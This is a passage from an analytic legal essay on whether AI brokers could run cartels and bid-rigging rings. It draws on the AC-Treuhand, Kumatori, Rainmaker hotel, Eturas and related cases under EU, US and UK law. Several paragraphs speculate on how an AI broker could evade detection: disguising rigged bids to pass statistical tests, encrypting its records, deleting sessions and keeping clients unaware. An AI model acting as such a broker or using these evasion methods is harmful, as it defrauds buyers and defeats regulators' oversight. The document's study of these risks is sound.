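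But the members needed the numbers at their own offices. They could not take the coloured sheets with them, so some copied the contents by hand. AC-Treuhand also gave out recent figures by telephone and sent sales data by post. Although its precautions kept the evidence in Zurich out of reach, more evidence accumulated at the producers.

### How the chemical cartels came to light

The peroxide producers began colluding in 1971, at first under a written contract. Theirs was the longest-lasting cartel the European Commission had uncovered by 2003 (*Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel*, 2003). It ended in late 1999, after the members failed to agree on new quotas. In early 2000 Akzo, the largest producer, confessed under the EU's leniency programme, which offers immunity or a smaller fine to cartel members that come forward. Akzo paid no fine, and the others paid nearly €70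 million.

The cartel fell apart before the confession, so a broker that was better at settling disputes over quotas might have kept the secret for longer, even if it handled documents no better.

Akzo also belonged to both heat-stabiliser cartels. Another member, the American company Chemtura, exposed them by applying for immunity, which led to surprise inspections of producers in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in February 2003. The inspectors found agendas, internal reports and handwritten notes. One document, from early 2000, gave the reason for holding the meetings in Switzerland.

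The notes were especially damaging because the Commission could compare them with the official minutes. For a tin meeting on 12 March 1998, it had both AC-Treuhand's minutes and two attendees' notes, and the notes showed what the group had really discussed.

The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) lists fines of €173.9 million. Chemtura and Akzo both asked for leniency. Chemtura paid nothing, but the Commission decided that Akzo had not cooperated enough and fined it €40.6 million.

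### Can a consultant break cartel law?

The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 in the peroxide case because punishing a firm that had only assisted a cartel was largely new. AC-Treuhand challenged the fine and lost. The Court of First Instance, in *A consultancy firm which has contributed to the implementation of a cartel* (2008), held that a firm could be liable without being active in the cartel's market, and that a minor role could reduce the fine but did not excuse the firm.

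In the heat-stabiliser case, the Commission fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each cartel. AC-Treuhand appealed to the EU's highest court. It argued that a cartel is an agreement by which firms limit their own competition, and that it had no competition to limit because it neither made nor sold stabilisers. It said it had only provided services under separate contracts. It also argued that nobody could have foreseen the penalty, since no court had yet ruled on such a case.

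In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fines on AC-Treuhand. The judges found nothing in the wording of the EU treaty that limits the ban to firms trading in the affected market. They also reasoned that AC-Treuhand's reading would leave authorities unable to stop a firm from actively helping a cartel, simply because it did business elsewhere. The contracts were no defence, because the whole purpose of the services was to achieve the cartels' aims, and AC-Treuhand knew it. The court's own adviser, Advocate General Nils Wahl, had thought that AC-Treuhand should not be liable, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2015) called it unusual for the court not to follow such advice.

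The AC-Treuhand ruling would also cover a company that runs an AI broker and sells nothing in its clients' market, if it has the knowledge EU law requires. The penalty might not deter such a company, because AC-Treuhand's two fines came to about 0.2% of the total fines in the case.

### The Kumatori contractors

The Kumatori Contractors Cooperative was a trade association of just over 20 small and medium-sized builders, who took turns winning the town's construction contracts. Kawai and colleagues, who showed why a ring might hide its winning bid, reconstructed the cooperative's methods from court rulings.

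The best-documented job is the rebuilding of a public housing complex in August 2006. The town's reserve price, the most it planned to pay, was 657 million yen (about $6.6 million). That was roughly 17 times the size of the ring's usual jobs, so members had an unusually strong reason to cheat. The cooperative's director, Mr Kitagawa, wanted the contract for his own firm, Imakatsu Construction. He asked the vice-director, Mr Nishio, whose firm was not bidding, to manage the other four bidders.

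The town handed out the project plans on 7 August. An employee of the cooperative immediately took them from the other four firms and kept them until the day before the auction. Nishio met a town official to find out about the town's cost estimate. On 21 August he and Kitagawa agreed that Imakatsu would bid 630 million yen and the other firms more than 700 million. The ring usually gave members their bids two days before an auction, but this time Nishio waited until the day itself. At the town office he gave each firm a cost breakdown to submit with its bid, and showed its representative a slip of paper with a number on it. Nobody else learned Imakatsu's bid. Imakatsu won, and the other bids ranged from 705 million to 723 million yen.

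The ring was expensive for the town. In 158 auctions between April 2003 and October 2007, the winning bid averaged 96.7% of the reserve price. After the prosecution, the average in the town's auctions fell to 76.7%, so on those figures the town had been paying about 26% too much. However, the 158 auctions are the ones residents chose to include in a lawsuit they brought. Across all the town's auctions in the cartel's last year and a half, including some with no cartel members, the average was 92.8%, which would put the overcharge at about 21%.

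In Kawai and colleagues' model, randomising the winning bid and hiding it from the other members raises the ring's expected profits by about 56%. But the ring would randomise only on contracts with a reserve price above roughly 330 million yen, because members have too little to gain from cheating on smaller ones. Of the 63 auctions used to fit the model, only the housing complex was that large. The 56% estimate therefore depends heavily on how often such large contracts come up, and the data provide little evidence about that.

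A police investigation, first reported in the news in October 2007, ended the ring. In March 2008 a court convicted Kitagawa, Nishio and two others of rigging the housing auction, and sentenced Kitagawa to 18 months in prison and Nishio to 14. Kawai and colleagues' history of the ring doesn't explain what prompted the investigation. The mayor, whom Kitagawa had supported, showed little interest in recovering the money from other contracts, so residents sued. The courts ordered the town to pursue the contractors for about 375 million yen.

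The bids had looked odd for years. On the ring's other large jobs, the gap between the two lowest bids averaged less than 1% of the reserve price. For the housing complex, the gap was 11.4%, and all four losing bids were above the reserve. But as Chassang and Ortner note, odd bids are rarely enough to win a case in the United States unless someone talks.

Firms can also learn to make their bids look normal. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, showed a random selection of Japanese firms evidence of illegal bid rigging. Those firms appeared to keep colluding, but their bids no longer failed the statistical test for collusion. An AI broker could probably disguise collusion more easily, by running the known tests on its recommended bids before sending them.

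### What an AI broker would change

Most of AC-Treuhand's work was clerical, and a language model with a spreadsheet could do it for very little money. Human brokers can also be cheap. Kawai and colleagues mention a ring of stamp dealers that paid a taxi driver a flat fee to pass messages between them. But a taxi driver could hardly have calculated quotas for every country in western Europe. The tin producers, whose market was worth about €77 million a year, could afford to hire a consultancy for that work, but three contractors who repair car parks could not, so cheap AI brokers might matter most in small local markets.

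Parts of the broker's job would be harder for software. AC-Treuhand sent a person to inspect the members' books, and Nishio stood in the town office on the day of the auction. An AI broker could check invoices every day instead of once a year, but only the ones the members gave it.

An AI broker could also take on far more clients. One person represented AC-Treuhand in both heat-stabiliser cartels for their entire duration, whereas an operator could run thousands of AI sessions at once. Having many clients would be risky for the operator, because one investigation could lead investigators to many cartels. But the chemical cases suggest that finding the other cartels can take a long time. Akzo confessed to the peroxide cartel in early 2000, and the raids on the stabiliser producers came three years later, after a second company had confessed.

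Both human brokers relied on records of past dealings. AC-Treuhand needed them to know who was over quota, and the Kumatori ring needed them to know whose turn it was. An AI broker that deletes its sessions would lack such a record, but its designers could store the history encrypted so that only the broker's own program could read it. Investigators might then find the file but be unable to read it.

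Replacing a human broker with an AI would remove a potential witness, but the change in what clients know may matter more. AC-Treuhand never confessed, refused to tell the Commission its turnover and fought the fines for years, but its clients had already exposed it. Chemtura's staff had sat in a room with their competitors and could say who was there and what they agreed. If each firm dealt only with an AI broker, its staff could describe their own requests and the answers they received, but perhaps nothing about the other members. Staff who did not know their firms were coordinating would have nothing to confess.

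A raid on the operator might find little beyond payment records and the broker's program. But the Commission built the stabiliser case from papers at the producers' offices and the producers' own statements, without relying on a raid in Zurich. Some of those papers existed only because AC-Treuhand would not let the coloured sheets leave the building. An AI broker that could repeat its instructions at any time would give people less reason to write them down. Someone would still have to pass the agreed prices on to the sales staff, as the stabiliser producers did at separate meetings in each country, and investigators could look for those messages.

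## When does sharing an intermediary become a conspiracy in US law?

Messages to sales staff can show that rival firms charged the same price. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a prosecutor or plaintiff must also prove that the firms agreed to do so. AC-Treuhand's clients had met in person and voted on new members, which made an agreement hard to deny. Firms that deal only with a broker could say that each simply hired the same adviser and took its advice. US courts have dealt with versions of that defence since the 1930s.

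Section 1 forbids every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Taken literally, this would include Arden's contract with the quarry, since every contract limits what its parties can do. The Supreme Court therefore held in 1911 that only unreasonable restraints are illegal. Judges also treat the three nouns as a single requirement that the parties must have agreed. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, repeated the usual definitions of an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The parties don't have to sign anything. Plaintiffs may prove a secret agreement entirely with circumstantial evidence, because outsiders rarely obtain direct proof.

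The statute doesn't specify who must make the agreement, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp points out, so a broker that builds no roads can still be a party. But how a court judges the arrangement depends largely on whether the competitors have also agreed with one another. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. If Arden, Brook and Carr all hire the same broker, the broker is the hub and the contractors are the spokes. Each contractor's agreement with the broker is vertical, and a court would normally judge it under the rule of reason. An agreement among the contractors themselves forms the rim, and it makes rigging bids through the broker illegal per se, even if the contractors never contacted one another.

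### How courts find a rim

In the leading case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two powerful Texas cinema chains had written to eight film distributors in 1934. He said his chains would stop showing their films at full price unless the distributors imposed conditions on the cheaper cinemas that showed the same films later. Those cinemas would have to charge at least 25 cents and stop showing the films in double bills. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the other seven had received the same demand.

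The Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy even though nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone risked losing business to the other seven, but all eight could profit by acting together. They had also abruptly changed the way they did business. The Court considered it enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and then took part.

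In *United States v. Masonite* (1942), the Supreme Court ruled that a hardboard manufacturer and its competitors had illegally fixed prices. Masonite owned patents on hardboard, a building material made from wood fibre. It signed contracts with competing suppliers under which Masonite made the board and set the price, and the competitors sold it as Masonite's "agents". Each competitor negotiated separately and claimed to have had its own reasons for signing, but they all learned in time that the others had signed similar contracts, and they carried on. The Court reasoned that letting one firm set the price for a group, whether by express delegation or mere acquiescence, is as illegal as setting the price together.

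In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the hub passed promises between the spokes. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of the toys in the United States and was worried about warehouse clubs, such as Costco, that sold the same toys for less. It pressed the large manufacturers to stop supplying the clubs with the toys it stocked, or to supply them only in bundles that made prices hard to compare. The manufacturers liked selling to the clubs, and each feared losing those sales to any rival that continued. Toys "R" Us therefore assured each manufacturer that the others would do the same, and later passed on complaints about those that did not comply. An appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with one another through the retailer.

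Apple played a similar part in *United States v. Apple* (2015). In early 2010 it was preparing to open an e-book store, and the big publishers were unhappy that Amazon sold new bestsellers for $9.99. Apple signed nearly identical contracts with five of them. The publishers would set the prices, up to caps of mostly $12.99 or $14.99, and Apple would keep 30%. Apple could also match any lower price elsewhere, which gave each publisher a strong reason to make Amazon charge more. During the negotiations, Apple told the publishers how many of the others had signed.

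Apple argued that it had only sought good terms for itself through a series of vertical contracts. Two of the three appeals judges said the restraint at issue was the agreement among the publishers, and that Apple was liable for organising it. The dissenting judge would have applied the rule of reason because Apple was a new competitor to a retailer that sold about 90% of e-books.

The plaintiffs in *Howard Hess Dental Laboratories v. Dentsply* (2010) failed to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the dealers themselves. Dentsply, the dominant US maker of artificial teeth, forbade its dealers to take on competing brands. Dental laboratories that bought the teeth accused Dentsply and the dealers of conspiring. The dealers had all accepted the same terms, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found nothing in the complaint to suggest that they had agreed with one another, and upheld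 the dismissal of the conspiracy claims. Five years earlier, however, the same court had ruled in a government case that Dentsply's policy unlawfully protected a monopoly.

A dental dealer that wanted to sell Dentsply's popular teeth had to accept the terms whatever other dealers did, but a film distributor had little to gain from the Texas conditions unless its rivals imposed them too. Similarly, hiring a broker to estimate costs makes sense for Brook even if no other contractor does it, but submitting a bid that is meant to lose makes sense only if Brook expects something in return.

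### From similar prices to an inferred agreement

Similar behaviour does not prove an agreement. If the price of asphalt jumps, all three contractors may raise their bids in the same week without any contact. They may also keep prices high through tacit collusion, which Section 1 does not forbid. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy is not enough.

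Judges decide many cases on this rule because they apply it before discovery, the stage when plaintiffs can demand documents and question employees. Customers who sued the users of a confidential broker would probably not have seen its instructions yet. But a complaint only has to show that discovery could reasonably be expected to turn up evidence of an agreement, not that an agreement is probable.

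Plaintiffs use plus factors, which are facts beyond the parallel conduct itself, to show that an agreement is plausible. The Third Circuit recognises at least three types: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two are often weak evidence when there are only a few sellers. Such firms always have a motive to keep prices high, and each may decide not to undercut the others simply because it expects them to respond. Three contractors in one region are in this position, so a court would want evidence that tacit collusion could not explain.

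An exchange of information can supply that evidence. Whether the exchange is itself legal depends largely on the structure of the industry and the type of information. Hovenkamp cites two Supreme Court cases. In 1921 the Court ruled against an association of hardwood producers that circulated detailed reports of individual members' sales, prices and stocks, and urged members not to overproduce. In 1925 it allowed an association of flooring makers to circulate average costs and past sales figures that did not identify individual firms.

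Even a lawful exchange can count as evidence of a conspiracy, because a firm that shows a competitor its current prices makes itself easier to undercut and may expect a favour in return. The Third Circuit has described giving away confidential prices as an act against a firm's own interest that tacit collusion may not explain. A confidential broker complicates this reasoning, because Brook gives up much less by submitting its costs if it believes that its rivals will never see them.

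### One pricing program, two appeals

The two most important recent rulings concern Rainmaker, software that forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends room rates. The hotel-technology company Cendyn bought it in 2019. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued Cendyn and several casino-hotels that used Rainmaker, claiming that the hotels' shared use of it had raised prices.

The Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nevada and other western states. By then the guests had dropped their claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, restrained trade. In August 2025 the court rejected this argument and upheld the dismissal. It viewed the licences as ordinary sales contracts that left every hotel free to set its own prices. Even if the hotels knew that their rivals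 used Rainmaker, that did not make them conspirators.

The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling exempts a whole category of agreements from the rule of reason, and that this conflicts with a 1918 Supreme Court decision. The guests made a related argument to the Supreme Court, but on 20 April 2026 it declined to hear the case (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*). The refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

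In the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the guests kept the hub-and-spoke claim. The trial judge dismissed it in 2024 for lack of a rim, but the Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price fixing by algorithm go forward, according to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. At this stage a court must assume that the complaint is true, so the judges made no finding about how Rainmaker works or whether anyone conspired. The guests will need much stronger support for their claims later in the case.

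According to the complaint, Rainmaker connects directly to each hotel's booking system and continuously collects the hotel's current, non-public prices and occupancy. It analyses them with the same data from competing hotels and recommends a rate for each hotel several times a day. The rates go into the hotel's system automatically, and hotels accept them about 90% of the time. Hotels can change a rate, but Cendyn allegedly reserves overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scores each hotel on how often it uses them.

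The guests also allege that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on its rivals' confidential data, and knew that its rivals understood this too. Cendyn had allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they could get much higher prices than they could independently. A former Cendyn executive had written in a trade publication that hotels should avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition. If these allegations are true, the hotels were in a similar position to the Texas film distributors, who each knew what the others had been asked to do.

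The complaint supports the claim with market data. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8%, while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Raising prices while renting fewer rooms would be odd for any hotel, and especially for a casino hotel, which also loses gambling revenue when a room is empty. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for hotels keeping prices up in these conditions.

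Other explanations are possible. One of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened in 2018 and may have taken guests from the rest, although a new competitor would normally push prices down. The hotels may also have begun to treat rooms as a business in their own right. According to state reports cited in the ruling, rooms brought in about 11% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and 19% in 2019. Successful price fixing could also have raised that share, so we can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

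The trial judge had dismissed the case for three reasons: the hotels had adopted Rainmaker at different times over 14 years, the complaint did not show that Cendyn pooled their data, and the hotels kept the final say on prices. The Third Circuit rejected all three. It said the parallel conduct that mattered was the hotels' continued use of the software from 2018 onwards, and that software that learns from data could become a tool for collusion only after enough rivals had joined. It found the allegations of pooling sufficient and thought it unreasonable to demand details of a secret program before discovery. The hotels' final say did not defeat the claim either, because firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they do not always stick to the agreement. The court added that a claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely ignored the recommendations.

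### Spreadsheets and a guy named Bob

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, warned that such reasoning could outlaw ordinary business tools. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same Excel pricing formulas, or shops by buying the same market survey. The Third Circuit took the warning seriously but thought the comparison left out most of the complaint. Petrol stations with identical spreadsheets each enter their own numbers and learn nothing from each other's. Rainmaker allegedly combined the hotels' confidential numbers and returned prices that each hotel could charge without fear of being undercut.

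The market survey is a harder example because it may well contain rivals' data. If it reports last year's average prices, a shop still has to decide what to charge and guess what the others will do. The legal risk grows as the figures become more recent and detailed, and grows further if the survey firm also recommends a price. No court has drawn a precise line between lawful and unlawful surveys.

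The judges made the comparison with human intermediaries using a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in 2017, when she was acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. In her example, "a guy named Bob" collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tells them all what to charge. Ohlhausen argued that if Bob may not do this, an algorithm probably may not either. AC-Treuhand and Mr Nishio, who handed the Kumatori builders their bids, both played roles close to Bob's.

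Under this test, using software is not a defence in itself, but the test doesn't settle when Bob's clients have broken the law. Suppose Bob advises three contractors and tells each one that it is his only client. He knowingly coordinates their bids, but the contractors are unaware of this, so a court would have trouble finding an agreement among them. The same question arises when the adviser is a program.

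### How far do the rulings conflict?

Law firms disagree about how far the two decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) says they create a split between the appeals courts in nearly identical cases. Arnold & Porter considers them largely reconcilable, because the guests in the two cities made different allegations and arguments.

| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
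| Claim on appeal | The separate licences, taken together, restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through the software |
| Use of rivals' confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance of recommendations | Similarly high | About 90% |
| Freedom to reject them | Hotels were free to do so | Overrides were restricted and scored |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case revived |

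Arnold & Porter's reading is more convincing as legal doctrine. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels formed a rim, because the guests had abandoned that claim. It also noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees an emerging consensus among courts that claims of an agreement can survive if the plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' sensitive data, and fail otherwise.

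There is still some tension between the rulings. The trial judge in New Jersey found no adequate allegation of pooling in the Atlantic City complaint, but the appeals judges found several. Another court could follow either reading. Hovenkamp goes further, saying that the Ninth Circuit's approach "seems quite wrong" and noting that the Las Vegas hotels followed the recommendations most of the time even though they didn't have to. The Department of Justice supported the guests in both cases and has maintained under two administrations that price fixing by algorithm can be illegal per se.

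Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, expected the hotels to take the case to the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether the hotels have done so or asked for a rehearing. The justices would have reason to step in, because the two cases are similar and pricing software has spread. But they often prefer cases with fully developed facts, and may want to see what other appeals courts decide first. For now, a firm that shares a pricing tool with its rivals faces a greater risk of a lawsuit in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth.

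### Applying the law to the three contractors

In requested coordination, the rim is easy to find. Arden, Brook and Carr knowingly ask the broker to choose a winner for the county's road contract, and each agrees to bid as instructed. Brook would not promise to bid above $4.9 million for a job that costs it $4.3 million unless it expected the others to give up later contracts in return. The three have agreed to rig the bids even though they delegated the choice of winner, as Masonite's competitors delegated the price. If Arden had made the request and the others had refused, there would be no agreement, and Section 1 does not punish attempts.

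Delegated coordination is harder to judge because each contractor asks only for better margins. Whether it is a conspiracy would probably depend on what each contractor knew. If all three know that the broker uses everyone's confidential costs to advise everyone, and they routinely follow its advice, the facts are close to what the Atlantic City guests allege, and a similar complaint would have a good chance of surviving in the Third Circuit. If they know they share a broker but believe it keeps their accounts separate, they look more like the Las Vegas hotels, and knowing that a rival uses the same service is not enough to show a conspiracy.

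A contractor can also come to understand the scheme gradually. Brook might sign up innocently and lose its first auction. But after a year in which the broker has told it to lose four auctions with very high bids and then win one at a large profit, Brook could hardly believe it was getting ordinary estimating advice. Masonite's competitors were liable because they continued after learning of one another's contracts. A court could apply the same reasoning to a contractor that kept following the broker's advice once the pattern was clear.

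If the contractors discussed the broker beforehand and decided together to adopt it, those conversations could also be evidence of a rim. Harrington's economic test supports the same inference, since a developer whose customers adopt its software jointly has reason to design it for their joint profit. Three separate purchases over several years would be weaker evidence, though the Atlantic City ruling shows that they would not rule out a conspiracy.

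In unwitting coordination, there is probably no rim. Brook thinks it has bought a private estimating service, and a firm cannot consciously commit itself to a scheme it doesn't know about. If none of the contractors knows about the scheme, each has only a vertical contract with the broker. The county could argue, as the Las Vegas guests did, that these contracts together restrain trade, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in their case, where each customer remained free to ignore the advice. The county might therefore pay an extra $600,000 for its road without being able to prove that any contractor had violated Section 1.

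The most awkward case is when only some of the contractors know what the broker is doing. If Arden and Brook know but Carr does not, Arden and Brook can form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Carr being used unwittingly. If only Arden knows, its rivals have agreed to nothing. Arden may still have an unlawful understanding with the broker's operator, but prosecutors could find it easier to charge a fraud on the county than a conspiracy among competitors.

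### When the broker returns only a price

If the broker gives Arden only a bid or a yes-or-no answer, Arden's lawyers could argue that the contractors had exchanged no information and so had no agreement with one another (no "rim").

The trial judge in the Atlantic City case accepted an argument of this kind. She called it a "fatal defect" that the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm. The Third Circuit disagreed. It was enough, at this stage, that Rainmaker allegedly gave each hotel the benefit of its rivals' data in the form of a recommended price, even if no hotel saw a rival's figures. Returning only a price therefore does not guarantee safety in the Third Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's position is less clear, because its footnote referred to sharing confidential information among the hotels, and a broker's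 operator could argue that using data is not sharing it.

The older cases suggest that this distinction should matter less than it seems. The Texas film distributors did not need to see one another's accounts, and the Kumatori builders who were told to lose never learned the winning bid. Rivals form a rim by committing to a common plan. A court can infer that commitment from an exchange of data, among other things, so a broker that hides the data removes some of the evidence but leaves any agreement intact.

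According to Hovenkamp, an agent that collects sellers' figures and returns them in aggregate is running an information exchange, which is often lawful. In his view, the arrangement becomes a price-fixing conspiracy if the agent also asks each seller to commit to charging the price it recommends, even though the sellers have made no promises to one another. This would cover a broker that gives out only prices, provided that its clients had agreed to follow them. But courts still look for a "rim", an agreement among the clients themselves, and the dental dealers case shows that identical promises to the hub may not create one. Those promises are stronger evidence of a rim when each client knows that its rivals have made them too.

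A yes from the broker can be even more incriminating than a price. Suppose Arden asks the broker whether Brook and Carr will also charge $50 a square metre for car parks if Arden does, and the broker asks them and answers yes. Arden has received the sort of assurance that Toys "R" Us carried between manufacturers, even though it has learned nothing about Brook and Carr's costs or current prices. A yes would be harmless if Arden had asked whether the quarry accepted $21.50 a tonne, because the quarry is not its competitor. A court would need to know what Arden asked and whom the broker consulted before it could interpret the answer.

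The broker's safeguards could help show whether its users conspired, because the parties approve its instructions before a session begins. A hotel that uses Rainmaker can plausibly say that it never knew how the software treated its rivals' data. Contractors who had all approved a written instruction to maximise their combined profit would find it much harder to claim ignorance, and their approval could itself be the "rim", the agreement among competitors that connects the spokes of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

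## Does using an AI broker let firms, operators or developers deny responsibility?

Few firms would approve a written instruction to maximise joint profit with their rivals. A more careful firm would give the broker a vague goal, ask no questions and let the session delete itself. If investigated, it could deny agreeing to anything, or say nothing and wait for someone to prove that it had. Whether the denial succeeds depends on what the law requires a firm to have known, while silence works only if too little evidence survives to prove an agreement.

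In the EU it is harder to claim that there was no agreement, because a firm can take part in a concerted practice without promising anything.

### The notice in the booking system

Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran an online booking system that travel agencies used to sell holidays on their own websites. On 27 August 2009, its administrator sent agencies a notice through the system's internal mail, saying that the system would cap online discounts at 3% from that afternoon. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. One agency reported the scheme, and the Lithuanian competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law, including agencies that had simply not objected.

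Some agencies replied that they had never read the notice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that sending a message does not prove that anyone read it (judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*). A national court may presume from other evidence that an agency knew of the notice, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it opened the notice late or not at all. If an agency knew about the cap and carried on without objecting, the court may presume that it joined a concerted practice.

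Such an agency could still clear itself by reporting the scheme, publicly distancing itself, or showing that it regularly gave discounts above 3%. The agencies could not know who else had received the notice, so the Court accepted that a clear objection to the administrator could be enough.

Clients of a confidential broker may not know who the other clients are either. If the broker told Arden that it would start coordinating bids for county roads on Monday, Arden should object to the operator and keep a copy of the objection outside the session. *Eturas* does not settle what happens if Arden's own AI agent reads the notice and no employee does. Arden would say that nobody at the firm knew, and an authority would probably answer that Arden had given the agent the job of reading its messages. The authority's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a firm could avoid knowing about any notice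 by having software read its messages.

### One contractor, three bids

Six months later the same court considered a firm that really had not known about the coordination. The Latvian city of Jūrmala had invited bids to supply food to kindergartens. According to Steptoe, a law firm, a company called Pārtikas kompānija drafted its bid, including prices, and sent it to a legal adviser, which passed it to a subcontractor that was also preparing bids for two rivals. One of the subcontractor's employees used the draft to set one rival's price about 5% lower, and the other rival's about 5% below that. The Latvian authority fined all three bidders, but a regional court cleared Pārtikas kompānija.

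In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice distinguished employees from outside contractors. A firm automatically answers for its employees, because they are part of it. It answers for an independent contractor's collusion only if one of the three conditions that Global Compliance News (2016) lists is met:

- the contractor was really working under the firm's direction or control;
- the firm knew of the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute to it;
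- the firm could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk.

The Court's adviser wanted to presume clients liable unless they could show otherwise, but the judges declined. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells found the judges' test less than satisfactory, particularly its last condition.

That condition matters most for an AI broker. Brook thinks it has bought a private estimating service, so its position looks much like that of Pārtikas kompānija. But Pārtikas kompānija did not know that its subcontractor was also preparing rivals' bids. A contractor that knows its rivals use the same broker, and has read about lawsuits over shared pricing software, would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk.

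Approving the broker's instructions could count against the clients in the EU too, because an authority could argue that they directed the broker, or could at least foresee what it would do. But an instruction that forbids the broker to use one client's data when advising another would help the client that approved it.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction, so the firm cannot escape liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price. The law firm Linklaters draws the same conclusion for AI agents. This reasoning is convincing for a bidding agent that Arden runs itself, but less so for a broker that three rivals share and none of them controls. Under the guidelines, using rivals' commercially sensitive information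 in a shared tool may amount to an unlawful exchange "under certain conditions", as Van Bael & Bellis (2023) summarise them. In January 2026, Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartel enforcement, named indirect information exchange as one of the Commission's concerns, according to *No-poach, information exchange, non-price collusion are on EU cartel radar, Jaspers says* (Hirst, 2026).

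UK courts have a test for information that passes between rivals through a supplier, which the Court of Appeal set out in 2006 in cases about replica football shirts and toys. Suppose one shop tells its supplier what it plans to charge, and the supplier tells a second shop. All three have colluded if (1) the first shop can be taken to have intended the supplier to influence the market by passing the information on, (2) the second shop can be taken to have known why the first shop disclosed it, and (3) the second shop used it to set its own prices. The judges doubted that the first shop should be liable if it did not in fact foresee how the supplier would use the information.

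With a confidential broker, Brook never sees Arden's costs. It receives a recommended bid that the broker calculated using them, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as passing the costs on. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), advises firms to make sure that rivals' sensitive information does not influence the pricing advice they get, even if they never receive the information themselves. A firm that could reasonably expect its recommendations to draw on a competitor's confidential data may be breaking the law, even if nobody has told it that they do. Providers can be liable too, for example if they advise rival businesses using confidential information from each.

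This advice appears stricter than the 2006 test, and a court would not have to follow it. A current investigation may clarify the law. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar. CoStar is also under investigation, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

CMA (2026) guidance on consumer law also tells businesses that if an AI agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible". A firm can break many consumer law rules without agreeing anything with anyone. But a cartel infringement requires an agreement or a concerted practice, and a firm's responsibility for what its agent did does not settle whether the firm took part in one.

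### Attribution and intent in US law

US companies are liable for what their employees and agents do within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if those actions violate the company's orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), managers had told a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, not to take part in a boycott of suppliers. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act.

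Software is not an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If Arden's bidding software submits a bid, Arden has submitted it. State laws on electronic commerce let two programs form a binding contract that no person has reviewed.

Two programs cannot necessarily form a conspiracy for their owners. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and courts have looked for that commitment in people. Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. In the RealPage case, the Justice Department also relied on what people understood. According to a Steptoe article on AI and antitrust agreements, the department argued that each landlord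 sharing data with RealPage understood, at least implicitly, that other landlords were doing the same and that they all benefited. Steptoe suggests asking whether a firm discussed the tool with its competitors, and whether the vendor told the firm which competitors were using it.

Criminal antitrust cases also require proof of intent, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). For price fixing and bid rigging, prosecutors generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement, so carelessness is not a crime under Section 1. They don't have to prove that the defendant knew the agreement was illegal.

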